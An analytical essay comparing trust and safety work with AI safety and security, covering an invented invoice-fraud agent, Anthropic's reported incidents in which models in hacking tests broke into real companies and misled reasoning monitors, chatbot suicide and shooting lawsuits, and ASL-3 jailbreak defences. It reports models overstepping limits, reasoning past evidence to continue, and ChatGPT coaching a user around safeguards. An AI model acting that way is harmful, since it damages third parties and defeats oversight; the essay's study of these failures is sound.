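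Qi and colleagues describe a dispute that shows how these habits affect judgment. Users sometimes trick a chatbot into giving instructions for a bomb, and critics of research on such tricks say the instructions are too naive to be dangerous. From a security point of view, the chatbot is supposed to refuse, so the system has failed if a user gets around the refusal, whether or not the instructions are dangerous. On this view, learning to protect refusals will matter more as models improve. A trust and safety investigator would also ask what else the user had requested. Somebody who also wanted to know when a particular building is busiest needs a different response from a bored student. Qi and colleagues accept that people sometimes attack AI systems out of curiosity or for fun, which makes it hard to distinguish attacks from ordinary use.

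### What they tell outsiders, and whose side the user is on

Knowledge about preventing accidents is usually safe to share. Qi and colleagues cite nuclear weapons, where the United States often found it easier to share safety techniques than security techniques, because explaining its security techniques could expose weaknesses in its own systems. Trust and safety teams have the same reason to keep their methods secret. For example, if a company announces that it catches spammers by how quickly they open accounts, spammers will open them more slowly.

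But the team also has to deal with customers who have lost their accounts. They want to know why, and some may be innocent. If the team explains exactly what led to the ban, an honest customer can appeal more easily, but a dishonest one can use the same details to return.

Trust and safety teams have tried to learn from cybersecurity companies, which have had longer to work out how rivals can exchange warnings. The Atlantic Council's *Learning from Cybersecurity, Preparing for Generative AI* (2023) includes information sharing and risk tolerance among its lessons. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Defragging Trust & Safety* (2025), a notice for a conference session that year, takes cybersecurity's information-sharing centres as a model and lists privacy, regulators' perceptions and a shortage of resources as obstacles. Privacy is probably the hardest to overcome, because a security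 team can often warn a competitor by sharing only the address of a malicious server, while warning one about a suspected groomer means accusing a person.

Trust and safety teams also face conflicts between users' interests. When a thief tries to get into an account, its owner and the security team want the same thing, but in a harassment complaint both parties may be customers. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's *The Future of Trust & Safety* notes that removing material to protect one user can bring accusations of stifling another's expression. Stamos and colleagues use the engineering term "over-constrained" for such problems, which have more requirements than any one answer can meet. For example, scanning private messages will find some people who prey on children, but it will also expose everyone else's messages to the scanner.

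### Eight thousand false invoices

In an invented case, a customer connects an AI agent, a model that can carry out tasks using other software, to an email account. The customer gives it a list of 8,000 small businesses and tells it to send each one a $180 invoice to renew its entry in a trade directory. The directory does not exist. If 2 per cent of the businesses pay without checking, the customer makes $28,800.

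The AI company's security staff find no intrusion. The customer signed in with their own password, paid with their own card and gave the agent permission to send mail. Nobody read or altered data without authorisation, and the service kept running. The finding would change if the card was stolen or the customer had used a trick to defeat the model's refusals. The case also looks different to the 8,000 businesses, whose security staff may well have trained their colleagues to watch for this kind of invoice.

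A safety engineer then compares what the agent did with what its designers wanted. The designers wanted it to send the customer's invoices to the customer's list with the right amounts, and it did, so an engineer who stops there will report that the system is working.

In safety engineering, a system can meet its specification and still be unsafe. Khlaaf accuses AI developers of avoiding safety work by treating meeting a specification as the same thing as being safe. Khlaaf's paper gives the example of a self-driving car that is required to move into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement forbids the car to cross into a lane if that would force another driver to brake, speed up or swerve beyond a set limit. The car could reach the correct lane and still break the safety requirement.

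A similar requirement could prevent the agent from billing more than 50 new recipients a day until somebody confirms that they ordered something. At that rate the fraud would take 160 days, so the engineer could make it much less profitable without knowing it was fraud. The limit would also reduce the damage from an honest mistake, such as a clerk pasting in the list of prospective customers instead of the list of real ones. But it would annoy a genuine publisher that had just gained 8,000 subscribers.

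Trust and safety has to find out whether the customer is committing fraud. An investigator might see that the customer opened the account last week, asked the agent to write "renewal" although there had been no earlier order, and is now receiving puzzled replies. The investigator can pause the agent's access to the mail account and ask for proof of the orders. If none arrives, the company closes the account and searches for others that have sent the same invoice. The rule against fraud is clear, but the evidence is hard to judge because a real directory with chaotic records might look much the same for a day or two.

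So the security staff can correctly report that there was no break-in, and the engineer that nothing malfunctioned, while the investigator correctly finds fraud. If the complaint goes to security or engineering first, it may go no further. A company can prevent this by requiring both teams to pass on any case where a customer may have meant harm, even when their own systems are working properly.

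### Three break-ins without an offender

By contrast, nobody meant to defraud or attack anyone in the incidents that Anthropic reported on 30 July 2026, but its models broke into the real systems of three organisations.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents that occurred during capture the flag, a standard exercise in which a model has to break into a made-up target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the testing company that provided the environment. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that some of its own models had escaped from a test and entered Hugging Face's systems.

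In one exercise, the invented target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took passwords and keys, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public library programmers use to install Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so it was available. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. In the last incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

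For the affected organisations, these were security incidents. The models exploited weak passwords and other basic faults, and CyberScoop reported that two of the three organisations had not noticed. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also presented the story as one of compromised systems, caused by a testing mistake.

Anthropic's own write-up is closer to an accident report. Either Anthropic or Irregular could have caught the problem by checking every path to the internet before starting, watching the logs as the tests ran, or telling the models which systems were off limits. Anthropic followed a "blameless postmortem" approach, which means looking for what went wrong in the process rather than for a culprit. Engineers like this method because people who expect punishment hide their mistakes. Trust and safety enforcement can hardly work that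 way, since it ends with a decision about a user's account.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but later changed its mind. In a longer assessment, it reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, and found two faults in the models' behaviour. The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they were reckless about harm while pursuing the task. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Even the research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it kept attacking in most reruns.

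On this second account, the engineering explanation is incomplete. Cutting the internet connection would have prevented the damage, as Anthropic believes, but the model would still have been reckless and could have acted that way on another occasion.

A ban would have achieved nothing here, because the models' user was Anthropic, which intended a harmless test. A warning would not have helped either, since it does not retrain a model. Trust and safety's detection tools can still help, because many of them respond to conduct without proof of motive. Anthropic found that the classifiers it uses to stop customers from hacking with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three break-ins reported in July. The classifiers were switched off so that the tests could measure what the models could do.

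Trust and safety staff's experience with excuses may also be useful for monitoring models. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. A fraud investigator who hears that 8,000 businesses all ordered a directory entry checks what the customer did. Monitoring a model likewise requires checking what it did, though other people are responsible for containment and retraining.

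### Do the existing maps have a place for trust and safety?

Alex Stamos's Stanford course gives the profession a place of its own. Stamos (2026), in *AI Safety Part I*, divides the people who work on AI's harms into four communities, each with its own question:

- The alignment community works on existential risk, over 4 to 25 years, and asks whether AI will kill us.
- Fairness researchers study bias and accountability in current systems and ask whether AI is discriminating.
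- Trust and safety deals with abuse that is happening now and asks how people are misusing AI.
- AI security deals with attacks on AI systems and asks how someone could hack them.

The false invoices clearly belong to trust and safety, but the break-ins by Anthropic's models are harder to place. Safety engineering is not among the four communities, and accidents appear only in a separate table that sorts problems by who causes the harm, where Stamos gives the example of a Waymo driverless car hitting a pedestrian. On Anthropic's first account, the break-ins would count as accidents, like the Waymo collision. On its second, they belong under alignment, which the table places years or decades away. They fit poorly there because the table treats misalignment as a threat to humanity, while the misaligned behaviour Anthropic found did about as much damage as an ordinary hacker might.

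Stamos also claims that trust and safety has decades of experience with problems that AI safety "is just discovering". Stamos has a stake in this claim, having worked in the field and now teaching it. The claim holds well for fraud by paying customers, which eBay was dealing with 25 years ago, but it is less convincing for a model that misreads its surroundings.

Scholars who separate AI safety from AI security mostly leave out trust and safety. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two by intention, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attacks. In its example, Alice sends Bob a message. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the text. Bob repeats the calculation, and if the numbers differ, he knows something went wrong. A checksum won't stop Eve, an adversary who alters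 the message and calculates a new number to match, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key only she and Bob have.

Now suppose Alice's message is a threat to burn down Bob's house. The checksum shows that the message arrived without errors, and the secret key proves that it came from Alice. Both protections have worked, but Bob is in danger, and neither safety engineering nor information security has tools meant for this problem.

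Lin and colleagues do discuss misuse, but they divide it between safety and security. They count harm from a chatbot's mistaken medical advice as a safety problem, and tricking a model into writing malicious code as a security problem. They define security as resilience against attacks on an AI system's data, algorithms or operations. The customer with the false invoices acted deliberately, as an attacker would, but attacked none of these. The paper recommends teams that include developers, safety engineers, cybersecurity experts, ethicists, lawyers and social scientists. It does not mention anyone whose job is to investigate customers.

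Qi and colleagues draw a looser boundary. They compare what safety and security protect, their threat models, how they frame problems and how they are governed, and they acknowledge that other communities, such as fairness and privacy, also matter. They treat an attacker breaking a protection as a security failure and the resulting damage as a safety failure. The invoice fraud caused damage without a break-in, so it could count as a safety failure in their scheme. But they associate safety mainly with accidents, and the 8,000 false invoices were sent deliberately.

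Khlaaf offers a way to include such cases without adding a profession, which is to count threats as a kind of hazard. A broad enough safety assessment can then cover security, and presumably abuse as well. This works for design, as the limit of 50 recipients showed, but less well afterwards, when somebody has to decide whether a particular customer is acting in bad faith and hear the appeal.

The terms "safety" and "security" are easily confused. Chinese and Russian each use one word for both, which Qi and colleagues say complicated nuclear negotiations. They worry that academics may ask for "AI safety" laws and assume that these include security, while officials read the term narrowly and leave it out. Similarly, US medical device manufacturers already had to manage risk, but in 2014 the regulator had to issue guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity. Even a law that names both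 safety and security could miss abuse by authorised customers if officials read both terms narrowly.

*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) calls AI safety a "boundary object", an idea that different groups can share without agreeing on what it means. The White House's 2022 blueprint for AI rights used the term to cover discrimination and unintended harm in normal use, while SB 1047, a Californian bill, used it mainly for mass casualties and huge financial losses. A model could be safe under one document and unsafe under the other. Wang sees some use in this vagueness because it lets such groups work together, but it also lets them put off deciding whose safety they mean.

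The Atlantic Council's *Scaling Trust on the Web* (2023) found no definition of trust and safety that suited every audience, and Badiei, Feerst and Sullivan wrote that the field had lacked an authoritative glossary of the kind cybersecurity has.

The scope of security work is also expanding. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts to rank what the field should do next. It placed planning for AI systems that attack the infrastructure they run on fifth among cost-effective projects. The lead author and several co-authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and, as the paper discloses, could profit from some of the recommendations. That is a reason for caution about the ranking, though Irregular also has unusually direct experience of the problem, having provided the environment for the tests in which Anthropic's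 models broke into real systems.

### Where the professions overlap

Trust and safety shares so much with neighbouring fields, including staff, that its culture is probably not wholly separate. According to Nisos' *The Cyber5 Podcast*, the field grew out of security teams that pursued fraud and customer support teams that dealt with abusive users, which converged over 15 to 20 years. Some companies still barely separate trust and safety from security. GitLab's *Trust & Safety Team* lists four security engineers and a security analyst at the software-hosting company. Their duties include reviewing requests to restore accounts and handling copyright notices, neither of which is a typical security job.

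GitLab is probably an extreme case, because people who abuse a site for programmers often do it with code. Moving between the professions can take some adjustment. Stamos, for example, found that most of what hurt users had no interesting technical component.

Fraud and spam are the oldest work that trust and safety shares with information security. A phishing message deceives a person, which concerns trust and safety, and then steals a password, which concerns security. Both professions also face opponents who adapt. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) held six-hour workshops with 43 experts on child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. In all five subjects, the experts described a contest familiar to security engineers, in which AI strengthens both attackers and defenders but attackers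 are likely to gain first.

The researchers invited people they knew of as experts, and most of the research team works at Google, so the study shows how some prominent practitioners think, not how the whole field does. The language of attack and defence fits scammers, who have a profit motive and invest in new methods, but it hardly fits two former friends insulting each other online, because they may swap roles within a week.

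The professions also appear to share adversarial testing, but "red teaming" means something different in each. In cybersecurity, Khlaaf explains, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use the term for probing a model until it produces something harmful, which Khlaaf would rather call stress testing. In trust and safety, according to Stamos and colleagues, staff who know a kind of abuse use a product as an abuser would, to find what its designers overlooked. For the invoicing agent, the cybersecurity exercise would test whether anyone noticed a break-in, and the AI developer's would test whether prompts could get the model to commit fraud. In the trust and safety exercise, staff would open an account and start billing strangers.

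Trust and safety most resembles safety engineering in its efforts to prevent harm. Kelley and colleagues write that the field used to respond after harm occurred and is now trying to build protection into products. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's *SbD*, a guide to safety by design, recommends anticipating a product's effects on users and society, much as engineers do in a hazard analysis. It also argues that this is good for business because it maintains users' trust and protects the brand.

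Aviation safety engineers have a stronger argument because an aircraft design must meet airworthiness requirements before approval. Trust and safety staff more often have to rely on persuasion. In the Stanford textbook's story about SnickSnack, a fictional video app, they meet before a new feature launches and correctly predict that criminals will use it to advertise exploited children. They write guidelines, train reviewers and start building a classifier, knowing they don't have time to finish it. The feature launches before they feel ready because the chief executive wants it released in time for a call with investors.

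## What do these teams do when a user may be in danger or dangerous?

A user who tells a chatbot about wanting to die or to kill somebody may be the likely victim, the likely attacker or both. When a thief breaks into an account, security staff know to protect the owner and lock out the thief, but here the owner is the person who may be in danger or dangerous. Closing the account can leave a suicidal person alone, and it also stops the company from seeing what a dangerous one writes.

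Some users are both in danger and dangerous. Fortune (2025) reported on the first suit to tie a chatbot to a homicide, filed over a murder and suicide in Greenwich, Connecticut. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man killing his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In a case like that, the son might need a crisis line and the mother might need a warning, but staff would have to judge both from the son's messages alone.

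### Answering someone who may be suicidal

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users each week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. That was 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users, according to Briefly's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT failed to direct people to help, such as a crisis line, about 9 per cent of the time. If the failures were spread evenly, they affected roughly 108,000 people a week.

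With numbers like these, the model has to respond first. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says ChatGPT should avoid helping with the harmful act, try to calm the situation and point the user to nearby crisis services. It should also encourage the user to contact a professional or somebody they trust, and in the most serious cases tell them to get emergency help.

A model can follow all of that and still misread the person. Someone who writes "I can't do this any more" may be talking about a dissertation. Anthropic took advice from ThroughLine, the crisis-support organisation, to reduce both such misreadings and flat refusals. It gave no before-and-after figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the advice improved Claude's answers.

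Moderators would struggle to handle these conversations instead, because they are not counsellors and somebody in crisis needs an answer within seconds. The number of staff needed is less of an obstacle. At five minutes each, reading one conversation from each of 1.2 million people would take 100,000 hours a week, or about 2,500 full-time staff, and the largest social networks have employed thousands of moderators.

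OpenAI contacts other people about a user in a few narrow cases. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, and both software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may alert the parent. The alert contains only what the parent needs to support the teenager, and parents cannot read the conversations. In April 2026 OpenAI was also preparing to let adults name a trusted contact for it to notify. It described calling the police only when other people are in danger. A plausible reason is that a relative can often help a suicidal person more than a police officer can, though some teenagers are in distress because of their parents.

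An outside test in November 2026 suggested that these protections often fail. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaigning nonprofit, posed as children and judged 41 per cent of ChatGPT's responses harmful, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The share rose to 82 per cent when testers used simple tricks to get around the safeguards. ChatGPT wrote a goodbye letter for a tester posing as a 13-year-old. Parents received no alert in almost every case where a child seemed to be in crisis.

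The 41 per cent figure doesn't measure how often real children get such answers, because the testers chose the questions and the centre decided what counted as harmful. The missing alerts are harder to dismiss, because OpenAI had promised to alert parents in exactly this situation.

### How a conversation became a product defect

Section 230 protects American social networks because their users write the posts, but a chatbot's words come from the company's own model. Bereaved families have therefore sued AI companies as makers of a defective product. Under strict product liability, they must show that a defect caused the injury but, unlike in a negligence claim, need not show that the maker was careless.

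In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide sued the company behind Character.AI. Her son had formed an intense relationship with one of its chatbots. *Speed-Running Content Moderation* reports that a federal judge treated the chatbot's output as a product and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected it as speech. The parties settled in early 2026, so no higher court ruled on the question, and the essay considers it open. It also mentions a smaller case that Air Canada lost after arguing to a civil tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity.

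*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns how a general-purpose chatbot responded to a user at risk of suicide. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August, claiming wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, told him about methods and dissuaded him from confiding in them.

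The Raines' complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious Adam's conversations were but didn't end them (Fortune, 2025). Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* adds that the account's self-harm flags rose tenfold, and that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did. The centre advised the family's lawyers, so these figures come from one side of the case. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for self-harm.

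OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its November 2025 response, it said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The referrals alone don't settle the question, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline and give dangerous encouragement in the same conversation. A user who has ignored dozens of referrals also probably needs a different kind of response.

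The Raines' argument implies that ChatGPT should have ended the conversation, while the thinking behind Anthropic's work with ThroughLine counts against cutting a distressed person off. These positions are more compatible than they seem, because a chatbot can refuse to discuss methods or to help keep a plan secret from the family and still talk about everything else.

The case was still under way in March 2026, according to the encyclopedia entry *Raine v. OpenAI*. In June a mother sued over her daughter's death, again blaming the chatbot's design, CBS News reported in *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. In October Tech Justice Law, which also represents the Raines, announced three more suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

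When a classifier flags danger, it also creates a record that the company could have known about it. If nobody acts, the family's lawyers in suits like these can show that record to a jury. That risk might tempt a company to look less closely, which would leave users worse off. It is safer for everyone if the company decides how to respond to flags before it turns the classifier on.

### Tumbler Ridge

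Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged the account, and human reviewers considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. About a dozen employees discussed the messages, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian authorities, but the managers decided against it. The Wall Street Journal reported the discussion, which The Decoder summarised in *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*.

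OpenAI banned the account. On 10 February 2026, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. About 25 other people were injured.

OpenAI has confirmed most of the sequence. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described the flag, the human review and the ban in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. She wrote that the reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning", which was then the company's test for going to the police. She also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users had missed. The company found it only after Van Rootselaar's name became public.

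The reviewers may have been right that nothing was imminent, since the attack came eight months later. This is more a flaw in the test than in how they applied it. A chat log seldom shows when someone will act, though it may show what they are thinking of doing. A user who seriously intended to act but had set no date would always fall below the old threshold.

By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria for reporting an account, with advice from specialists in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. It no longer expected a user to mention the target, the means and the timing. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria it would report the June 2025 account. She promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and periodic checks on the software's thresholds.

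O'Leary said the test had changed "several months" earlier, and OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked for a date. If the change came before February, OpenAI already had the looser rule while one of the accounts it had previously banned met that rule and had not been reported. Solomon later announced that OpenAI would recheck past cases under the new standard, but OpenAI's spokesperson did not specifically confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

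Altman wrote to the town in the spring that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police, but the company is contesting the lawsuits. By September, 37 claims were before the courts (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). That month British Columbia filed its own suit in California, alleging that OpenAI's leaders had rejected a staff recommendation to notify the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). The province says one phone call could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

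A call to the police might have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but that depends on what they would have found and done in the summer of 2025. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the victims' suits, arguing that they belong in Canada because the police officers, school officials and mental health providers who could give evidence are there. In its motion, OpenAI also says the cases will overlap with Canada's examination of its own institutions, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). In a separate suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where staff had read the shooter's messages and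 some had wanted to call the police.

On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered that Van Rootselaar's conversations be made public on 8 December, except for those about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had fought to keep them sealed. The magazine Mother Jones had already published parts of them, relying at least partly on unnamed sources. It reported that ChatGPT had advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction. If that is accurate, the decision about the police was not the only failure, because the model also gave answers OpenAI had tried to prevent.

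Corley called ChatGPT's responses a central issue in the cases because the user had identified herself as a minor struggling with her mental health. In June 2025, the reviewers were assessing whether she was a danger to others, but a colleague who handled self-harm could have read the same account and asked who was looking after her.

### Two hundred reports and a stricter chatbot

OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. That is a little over two a day. (Its reports of child sexual abuse material, which follow a legal duty and need no prediction about anyone's future, ran to about 700 a day in the first half of the year, on the figures in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.)

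Nobody outside the company can tell whether 200 referrals is high or low. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no baseline. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI published no figure for an earlier quarter and no breakdown by country or by what the police did next. OpenAI linked to two news stories in which a referral had made a difference. A first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. It would be most useful if it counted mistaken referrals and the users OpenAI decided not to report who later hurt someone.

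The same announcement included new limits on what ChatGPT will discuss. All users will get less detail about past mass attacks, even when the information is elsewhere online. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that ChatGPT will not reconstruct an attack or explain how the attacker obtained the weapons, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. People can still ask about warning signs and the effects on victims. The limits make ChatGPT less useful to a historian of school shootings, and a determined attacker can still use a search engine. The rule makes more sense as a way to stop a chatbot from feeding a user's fascination with attacks over months of conversation, which search results cannot do in the same way.

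If a conversation shows signs that someone is fixating on violence, ChatGPT will be able to end it, and OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. OpenAI acknowledged that it was still working out how to recognise the signs reliably. It also has to keep this measure from conflicting with its self-harm policy, under which ChatGPT tries to keep the user talking. A teenager who writes about shooting classmates and then himself could trigger both.

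### When should a company call the police?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers examine 10,000 users with alarming messages in one quarter, and that 10 of these users will go on to attack someone. Under a strict test, the company reports 200 users to the police, including 4 of the attackers. It misses the other 6 and reports 196 people who would have hurt nobody. Under a looser test, it reports 5,000 users, including 9 of the attackers. It misses 1 and reports 4,991 harmless people.

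The looser test finds five more attackers but also produces 4,795 more mistaken reports, or 959 for each additional attacker. Someone who favours a low threshold can accept this because a school shooting is far worse than an unpleasant police interview. The police can also check things OpenAI cannot see, such as whether the person owns a gun or has come to their attention before. On this view, a company shouldn't wait for complete evidence before making a report, because it will only ever have part of it.

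One argument for a high threshold for reporting users to the police is that reports can harm people who pose no threat. Novelists write about murder, and so do people frightened by their own thoughts. A report gives their private conversations to the state, and officers who expect an armed suspect sometimes hurt people. ChatGPT also has users in countries where the police are themselves the danger. If people learn that a dark conversation may lead to a police visit, some will stop having such conversations, including suicidal users whom the model might have persuaded to call for help. Police who receive thousands of these reports, nearly all of them mistaken, may also begin to treat them as routine.

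The old rule required a risk to be both credible and imminent. The Tumbler Ridge case supports loosening the imminence requirement more clearly than the credibility requirement. Dropping the expectation that users will reveal a target and a date removes a condition that few chats can meet, while requiring credibility still protects novelists. OpenAI keeps the word "imminent" in its current policy but applies it more flexibly, so much depends on how its reviewers interpret a word that led to the wrong result in that case.

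A company can also respond without referring a user to the police. A pause or a message to a parent disrupts a harmless user's life much less than a police visit, so weaker evidence can justify it. In June 2025 OpenAI had few options between a ban and a call to the police. Since July 2026 it has told parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. A ban alone did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT, so it is worth checking whether users banned for violence have returned, whatever the company decides about the police.

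### Guessing a user's age

Several of these protections depend on knowing who is a child. OpenAI estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as behaviour, rather than asking everyone for proof, and moves those it takes for teenagers into what OpenAI (2025) called a more protected version of ChatGPT. *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* (Curry, 2025) reported that the company added principles for under-18s to the Model Spec in December 2025. Under the October 2026 changes, teenagers will also lose access to practical information about weapons and security systems, even if nothing suggests that they mean harm.

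A company that banned minors would still have to identify them, and OpenAI opposes such a ban. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) compares it to keeping an earlier generation off the internet until 18, and reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information or similar work. OpenAI has an obvious interest in keeping young customers, but the comparison is somewhat persuasive.

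An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager will notice the restrictions and can prove their age through Persona, an outside verification company. If the system misjudged 1 per cent of 700 million adults, 7 million people would have to do this or accept the restrictions. The opposite mistake is harder to detect, because a 15-year-old treated as an adult has no reason to complain. OpenAI has published no figure for adults wrongly placed in the teenage version. The number of teenagers the system misses would be even harder to establish, because OpenAI would first have to learn their real ages some other way.

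Those missed teenagers are central to the argument over adult content. In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, on the principle of treating adult users like adults. The principle is reasonable, and many novels contain more than a cautious chatbot will write, but it makes each error about age more serious, because a teenager who passes for an adult could get erotica as well as less careful answers about weapons. One allegation in the Tumbler Ridge cases is that ChatGPT responded to requests for violent sexual fantasies from a user who had described herself as a minor, so the company would not have needed to predict her age.

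Asking every adult for identification before showing sexual material would keep most children from seeing it. It would also create records linking people's names to their sexual interests, and the company's users already have reason to wonder who reads their conversations.

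## What happens when abuse teams handle biological and cyber risks?

A catastrophic-risk team may conclude that a model might help somebody make a biological weapon. If the company still wants to release the model, it has to pick out the dangerous requests among millions of harmless ones, decide which customers to trust, and catch the people who get past its checks. Trust and safety staff had done this kind of work against fraud and spam for years, and plans for preventing catastrophes came to depend on their methods.

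### From a test result to a blocked answer

Anthropic has had a framework for catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since September 2023. As it stood in May 2025, the policy allowed the company to release a model with baseline protections if the model's abilities were well below certain thresholds. A model that had crossed a threshold needed stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). A model reached the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use such a weapon.

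Anthropic first applied ASL-3 protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. Its previous model had improved on tests that stand in for weapons work, but was still far enough below the weapons threshold to go without them. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of those tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic acknowledged in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it did not know whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, so it applied the protections as a precaution. It released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, with the baseline protections.

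This was a reasonable way to handle an inconclusive test. Tests of dangerous abilities take longer to interpret as a model nears the threshold, and Anthropic wanted to practice running the protections before it needed them. But some customers with innocent questions about biology would get refusals because of a danger that might not exist.

The framework required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". In October 2024 Anthropic outlined methods for meeting this standard that would be familiar to anyone who had worked at a large platform. The company would vet certain customers, run classifiers on requests and answers during the conversation, use slower and more thorough models to check conversations afterwards, and quickly repair the classifiers when somebody found a way past them. By May 2025 it was also working with threat intelligence firms that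 watched public forums and black markets. It borrowed the bug bounty, a reward for finding and reporting a serious weakness, from information security.

At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic was not trying to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for the nerve agent sarin. Experts had advised the company that making these weapons involves many difficult steps over a long time, so a model would be most dangerous as an adviser throughout the process. Anthropic therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that reliably get it to ignore its restrictions on question after question.

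Information security staff handled the other half of ASL-3's requirements, which was protecting the model's weights from theft. A thief could run a stolen copy without classifiers, and Anthropic would have no account to close. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* mentions more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weight files are very large, Anthropic hopes the limit will eventually make copying them out slow enough for someone to notice in time.

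Anthropic rewrote its whole Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, explaining that it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent (Anthropic, 2026). The version that took effect on 8 July (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026) is organised around a roadmap of safety goals and Risk Reports, in which the company estimates the risk from all its deployed models. Notes on the safety levels now appear in an appendix. Enforcement matters just as much under this arrangement, because the risk from a model that could help make a weapon depends partly on how often the classifiers and account checks fail.

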